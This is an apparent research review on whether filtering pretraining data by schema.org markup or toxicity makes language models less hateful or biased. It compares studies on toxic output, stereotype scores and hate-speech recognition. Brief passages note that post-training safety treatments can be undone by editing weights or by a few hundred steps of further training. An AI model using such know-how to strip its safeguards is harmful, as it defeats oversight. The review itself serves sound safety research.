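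A simple random sample would include too little writing from small groups. Deas and colleagues found that African American Language made up as little as 0.007% of documents in one general-purpose collection, or 70 in a million. A researcher would need to search for such text specifically and then check how much of it the filters kept.

A filter should also be compared with other filters. A loss that looks acceptable next to an unfiltered collection may be unnecessary if another filter removes as much hate speech and keeps more of the group's writing, as the toxicity filter does in the example. Developers can also make up for some losses by adding sources, as Gururangan and colleagues recommend. For instance, someone who used a markup filter in 2021 could have added specific Black newspapers, with their permission.

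No study has made these counts for schema.org markup, but the AboutMe data would be a good place to start. They link millions of Common Crawl sites to their creators' occupations and locations. A researcher could check which of those sites had markup, compare the rates across groups, and have people label samples of the kept and dropped pages for hate speech.

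## Does filtered text produce a less hateful or less biased model?

Removing toxic text from training data makes a model write less toxic text, but it can also make the model worse at recognising hate speech. There is less evidence on bias, and it comes mainly from an experiment with a very small model, which showed less preference for stereotypes after researchers deleted toxic sentences from its training data. None of these results come from filtering by schema.org markup.

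Researchers test for toxic output by having a model continue a text and scoring the continuation with a toxicity classifier. They test for biased associations by checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotype than to a similar sentence without one. They test recognition by having the model sort hateful or toxic text from harmless text.

Filtering can improve one outcome and worsen another. A model that has rarely seen a slur is unlikely to write it, but may fail to flag it in someone else's post. A model can also write politely and still treat a bookkeeper as probably dishonest because the bookkeeper is Tavian.

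### Toxicity filters and quality filters

The broadest comparison is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), for which Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models. Each has 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so they are small by current standards. In one group of experiments, they used Perspective to score the documents in C4 for toxicity, removed those above a chosen score, and trained a new model on the rest. In another, they removed the documents that PaLM's quality classifier rated lowest. They used a version of C4 without its usual blocklist.

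The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all of C4. The figure for toxic output averages the results from three sets of prompts, one of which concerns gender, race and religion. Before testing recognition and question answering, the researchers trained each model further on examples of the task.

| Text removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
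|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Lowest quality, mild filter | 91% | +7.3% | −0.1% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, strict filter | 46% | +9.6% | +1.8% | +0.7% |

The strictest toxicity filter halved toxic output but discarded 39% of the text. A filter that removed about 5% of the text, as Apertus's does, lowered toxic output by only 9%. C4's blocklist removed 21% of the text and lowered toxic output by 25.6%, less than the toxicity classifier did when it removed a similar amount.

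Filtering weakened recognition of hate speech the most. On the harder of two rounds of DynaHate, a set of deliberately difficult hate speech examples, the strictest filter lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6. The model trained on C4 without its *least* toxic documents recognised toxicity best, so Longpre and colleagues advise developers who want a good detector to filter this way.

The quality filter improved question answering but, according to the paper's figures, also made toxic output more common. The size of that increase is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ noticeably on the prompts about gender, race and religion. With the other set as the baseline, the increases fall from 7.3% and 9.6% to about 3% and 4%. Removing the *highest*-quality quarter of the text also raised toxic output by 9.7%, which would be odd if high-quality text were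 the cause. It is safer to conclude that the quality filter did not reduce toxic output, which fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that such classifiers keep most flagged sentences.

The toxicity results also have a weakness, because the filtered models trained on less text and the paper includes no models trained with the same amount of text removed at random. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this loss of text may explain the drop in question answering. Perspective also selected the documents and scored the output, which gave the filter an advantage it would not have with human judges.

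### Removing whole sources

A schema.org filter selects sites without scoring their text for harm, so the closest experiment is by Longpre and colleagues. They removed one source at a time from The Pile and trained a model on each version.

| Source removed | Share of The Pile removed | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2% | +4.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% |
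| Books | 7% | −6.2% | −1.3% | −2.7% |
| Pages shared on Reddit | 7% | −5.2% | −1.5% | −1.4% |
| Common Crawl pages | 27% | −2.1% | −1.9% | −4.8% |

Wikipedia and many books are edited, but removing Wikipedia raised toxic output and removing books lowered it. A developer who switched from Common Crawl to edited text could therefore get a more or less toxic model, depending on the text they chose. Removing the Common Crawl pages, which make up more than a quarter of the collection, affected toxic output less than removing the books did. With only one model per version, differences of a few per cent may be due to chance.

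### Filtering without shrinking the data

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained several small models on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, replacing removed examples with clean ones to keep the amount of text constant. One filter removed examples containing banned words, and another removed those that Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, scored above 0.25.

The researchers gave each model prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, had it write 25 continuations per prompt, and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. This measure gives high numbers even for fairly mild models. If every continuation had an independent 2% chance of being toxic, about 40% of the prompts would count. The table shows the results for a model with a billion parameters. The researchers used a different classifier to score "implicit" toxicity, which includes stereotypes and veiled insults.

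| Training text | Toxic, by Detoxify | Implicitly toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 59.1% | 56.3% |
| Word filter | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| Toxicity filter | 35.7% | 41.0% |

The toxicity filter reduced the first measure by 40% and the second by 27%. The amount of text was the same, so a shortage of data can't explain either reduction. The model also predicted ordinary text about as well as before, although its accuracy in guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.9% to 49.1%.

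Implicit toxicity may have fallen less because a filter catches rants more easily than politely worded contempt. Or the first result may overstate the filter's effect, because Detoxify both selected the training text and scored the output. Coalson and colleagues call that result a best case for the filter. Even then, 51.3% of the toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation from the filtered model, down from 84.8%.

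### Deleting toxic sentences from a small model's training text

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) tested whether removing toxic text also reduces bias. A BabyLM is a language model trained on no more words than a child might encounter by the age of about 13, around 100 million. Its training text includes transcripts of speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. The model tested resembled BERT, so it learned to fill in hidden words and did not write continuations.

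The text was fairly toxic despite its sources. Classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of these and agreed with the label for the vast majority. Many contained slurs or very aggressive language.

The bias score is the average of two tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both use pairs of sentences, such as "The Tavian cashier stole from the till" and the same sentence about someone from another group. Each test's score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. Like the word-association tests, these can miss biases that nobody thought to include.

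The researchers then trained the model on three altered versions of the text and compared the results with the original.

| Change to the training text | Bias | Performance on language tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the toxic sentences | Fell slightly | Rose slightly |
| Delete the toxic sentences | Fell significantly | Fell slightly |
| Delete as many harmless sentences | Did not match that fall | Fell by a similar amount |

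The third version is the control, needed because deleting toxic sentences changes both the kind and amount of text, and either could lower the bias score. The amount is a concern because better language models tend to score as more biased. The correlation between performance and bias was 0.83 across nine BabyLMs and 0.75 across 16 standard models. A model that has learned less about language has also learned fewer stereotypes, so a filter that only made the model worse at language could appear to make it fairer.

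In an invented example, deleting toxic sentences lowers the score from 60 to 56, and deleting the same number of harmless ones lowers it to 59. Losing text accounts for one point of the first drop, and the choice of sentences accounts for the other three. In the real experiment, both deletions harmed performance about equally, but deleting the toxic sentences reduced bias more. This is better evidence that the toxicity mattered than a comparison with the original text alone.

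Deleting random harmless sentences doesn't control for how often the text mentions particular groups. Toxic sentences probably mention ethnic groups, women or gay people more often, so deleting them would also remove many of the passages from which a model learns anything about those groups, good or bad. A stricter control would delete harmless sentences that mention the same groups as often as the toxic ones do.

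Trhlik and colleagues told the language model Llama 3.3 to rewrite each sentence to be non-toxic "without changing its meaning", and dropped the few sentences it couldn't clean up. Bias fell only a little, and they suggest this is because Llama brought its own style and biases into the text. The instruction to keep the meaning may also have preserved prejudice. If "Tavians are vermin" becomes "Tavians are an undesirable presence in the town", the new sentence is milder and would probably pass a toxicity filter, but it is still prejudiced.

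The paper calls the fall in bias after deletion significant but shows it only as a curve, so its exact size is unclear. It shows repeated runs with different random starting points only for another experiment, in which the researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every gendered sentence. Adding these copies lowered bias consistently, while duplicating random sentences had only a small effect. Having a model randomly change the gender or race of the people mentioned lowered bias even more and slightly improved performance. A developer mainly concerned with stereotypes may therefore get better results from balancing the text than from removing its worst sentences.

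### What small models can show

Training this model takes about 30 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), compared with more than 500 for BERT. Because training takes so little compute, Trhlik and colleagues could run a control, which larger studies often lack.

To check whether the results might carry over to BERT, the researchers applied a few existing methods for reducing bias to both it and the small model. The two responded very similarly, with a correlation of 0.98. But these methods altered models that were already pre-trained, so the comparison doesn't directly show that BERT would respond the same way to filtered training text. They recommend using small models to find promising methods, which others should then test on larger ones.

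The experiment also can't show whether a chatbot trained on filtered text would write less hate speech, because the model it used does not write text. It did not test whether the model became worse at recognising hate speech, which Longpre and colleagues' results suggest it might.

### Do models need some exposure to harmful text?

Most developers train a model further after pre-training, often to make it polite. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this later training works better if the pre-training data included plenty of toxic text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4 plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and they trained each version twice.

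Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal numbers. Because there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* other than *i*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept is at right angles to every other concept, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Suppose that toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with informal writing. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would then also push it 0.8 units away from informal writing, and it would start to sound stiff.

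In a test network with 12 patterns and four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled with the others as the researchers added more examples of it. They expected toxicity to behave the same way in a real model. Simple classifiers that read Olmo's internal numbers detected toxicity slightly better, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on C4 alone.

The researchers then applied several methods for reducing toxicity. Prompting means telling the model to be respectful. Steering means shifting the model's internal numbers away from toxicity while it writes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, with one marked as preferred. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. The ToxiGen prompts are about 13 demographic groups, including ethnic and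 sexual minorities.

| Treatment after pre-training | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Before any treatment to reduce toxicity, the model trained on some 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model, which is consistent with the filtering studies. After steering, DPO or supervised fine-tuning, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. The advantage was large for steering and DPO but small for supervised fine-tuning, and it began to shrink once 4chan text made up more than about 10% to 15% of the training data.

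The experiment has no control like the one in the BabyLM study. The amount of C4 stayed constant, so the models trained with 4chan text also trained on more text in total. Adding the same amount of harmless forum posts instead would have shown whether toxicity itself helped or whether informal writing was enough.

The experiment also tested much larger changes than a schema.org filter would make. Even the "clean" C4 contains some hate, and GPT-4o labelled 0.3% of its pages as promoting hate or violence in Mendu and colleagues' study. The smallest addition of 4chan text was 5%, whereas a markup filter might reduce the share of hateful pages from 0.2% to 0.1%. The experiment gives little reason to expect such a small change to make a model harder to steer.

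In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about when to deal with harmful text. They argue that later training makes a model safe only superficially, because it does not erase what the model has already learned. For their 1.7-billion-parameter model, SafeLM, they scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and used the scores to filter 600 billion tokens. They also had a language model rewrite harmful pages with explanations and context, which produced another 100 billion tokens.

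One original page contained the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and the remains of a comment form. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynching was part of a painful history of racism. The researchers turned the most harmful pages, scored 4 or 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They also marked harmful passages with a special tag so the model could avoid text likely to be followed by that tag.

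Together, these measures reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on standard benchmarks but some unnecessary refusals. This reduction cannot be attributed to filtering alone. It is also only indirect evidence about hate speech, because the harmful answers were of many kinds, including help with hacking and fraud.

The two papers disagree less about exposing models to harmful text than their titles suggest. Maini and colleagues also want the model to learn about lynching and racism, and warn that deletion would leave gaps in its knowledge. But they tag the harmful passages they keep, whereas Li and colleagues add 4chan posts without labels. In IF-GUIDE, Coalson and colleagues take a third approach, keeping toxic passages in the training text but penalising the model for predicting them. With this method, 6.5% of prompts led to a toxic continuation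 from the billion-parameter model, compared with 35.7% after toxicity filtering. The model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Still, the result suggests that keeping harmful text and labelling it as a bad example can be more useful than deleting it.

How much a developer gains from filtering depends largely on what happens after pre-training. Developers who release a model without further treatment have good reason to filter, since every comparison here found that more toxic training text led to more toxic output from untreated models. Those who plan to use DPO or steering have less reason to remove every toxic page. But anyone who can edit a published model's weights can also undo those treatments, and Li and colleagues' 4chan model would then be more toxic than the one trained without 4chan text.

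### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked very well against one kind of harm, that related to biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on the subject and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. They trained all the models on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models were not trained on less data.

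Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the topic without hurting their performance on unrelated ones. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, whereas safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

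O'Brien and colleagues also ask whether filtering helps against all kinds of harmful behaviour. One hypothesis is that it durably removes knowledge but not tendencies, such as a readiness to insult people. A laboratory technique may appear in only a few documents, and a model that has never read them can't easily work it out. But a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words without any special knowledge, and a few examples in a prompt may be enough to set the tone.

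The strong form of the hypothesis, that filtering has no effect on a model's tendencies, is wrong. Toxicity filters reduced toxic output in both studies that tested them, and deleting toxic sentences reduced bias in the BabyLM. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a related effect from adding text: synthetic documents in the pre-training data improved models' starting tendencies to behave as intended, and this complemented later training.

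The weaker form of the hypothesis concerns durability, which the BabyLM result doesn't test. Trhlik and colleagues measured bias during and at the end of pre-training, but did not try to make the model relearn its stereotypes. To test durability, researchers could train models with and without toxic text, then train both on small amounts of hateful text and count the steps until they are equally toxic. If the filtered model caught up almost at once, that would support the hypothesis. A second test with harmless text would be closer to ordinary use, since developers often adapt a model to a new task without wanting to change how toxic it is.

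It is also unclear whether a stereotype counts as knowledge or behaviour. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure the probabilities a model assigns to text, so a bias score may reflect what the model has learned about the world as much as how it tends to behave. If so, the hypothesis would predict the fall in bias after deletion. Recognising hate speech also depends partly on knowledge, such as what a coded insult means. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the strictly filtered models remained worse at this task even after training on labelled examples. This is some evidence that filtering can durably remove such knowledge, which is a drawback for recognising hate speech.

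### What filtering costs in performance

Every filter also discards text that a model could have learned something else from. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering improves a model at all when computing power is not a constraint. They drew random samples from Common Crawl, applied five widely used filters, and trained models of different sizes on the filtered and unfiltered versions, often repeating the same text many times. The filters kept between 2% and 50% of the text.

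With little computing power, the filtered versions gave better models. But on the smallest sample, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five filters for models with at least 330 million parameters. Larger models could even benefit from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. The researchers suggest that a large enough network can process bad text in components that barely interact with those it uses for good text, while a small network lacks the capacity to keep them separate.

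For the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text in its source, the paper projects that using no filter would become the best choice only at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times its estimate for the largest current training runs, and that filtering would remain important below that scale.

Mohri and colleagues judged the models by how well they predicted three collections of text and how they scored on common benchmarks, such as science questions. These measures do not cover hate speech or social bias. A model can improve on them while becoming more toxic, so the paper's conclusion that "the best data filter is no data filter" applies only to general performance.

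Their explanation might apply to some hateful text. A large model may learn to associate slurs with certain kinds of page and produce them only when a prompt resembles such a page. This would not stop the model from reproducing an association spread thinly through ordinary writing, such as one between a nationality and crime, because no separate kind of page would mark it as unreliable. These studies tested neither prediction.

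How much text a schema.org filter keeps depends on the type of markup. A filter that accepts any structured markup keeps about half of Common Crawl, as much as the loosest filter that Mohri and colleagues tried. CCQA, which uses only question markup, contains about 13 billion words, or perhaps 17 billion tokens, including repeats. That is about a thousandth of the roughly 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3 trained on, according to Trhlik and colleagues. A developer could therefore use CCQA as part of a large model's training data, but not as all of it, and any reduction in hate speech within CCQA would hardly change the total.

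### Training a model on marked-up pages

Most of these experiments selected text by how harmful its content was. Coalson and colleagues and Trhlik and colleagues selected by toxicity, Maini and colleagues by a broader safety score, and O'Brien and colleagues by a dangerous topic. Mohri and colleagues used general quality filters. Li and colleagues added text from one notorious source. Only Longpre and colleagues compared models trained with and without several ordinary sources, some of them edited.

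None of these studies trained a model on pages chosen for their markup. Huber and colleagues did so with CCQA, but they tested question answering. The results for toxicity filters can't be used to predict the effect of choosing pages by markup, because nobody has established that marked-up pages contain less toxic text than other pages.

A direct test would not take much compute. The public WebFAQ datasets could supply 100 million words of marked-up English text. Researchers could compare it with two equally large samples of unmarked text, one chosen at random and one matched for topic and length. Four runs on each of the three samples, at 30 GPU-hours per run, would take 360 GPU-hours, less than a single run of BERT.

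That would measure biased associations. Measuring toxic output requires a model that writes, such as the one Li and colleagues used, which took up to 12 hours per run on 16 GPUs (192 GPU-hours). Such a model also needs far more text, about 20 billion tokens, so the researchers would have to combine several crawls or accept more types of markup. They could then test whether any improvement in the same models' output had made them worse at recognizing hate speech.
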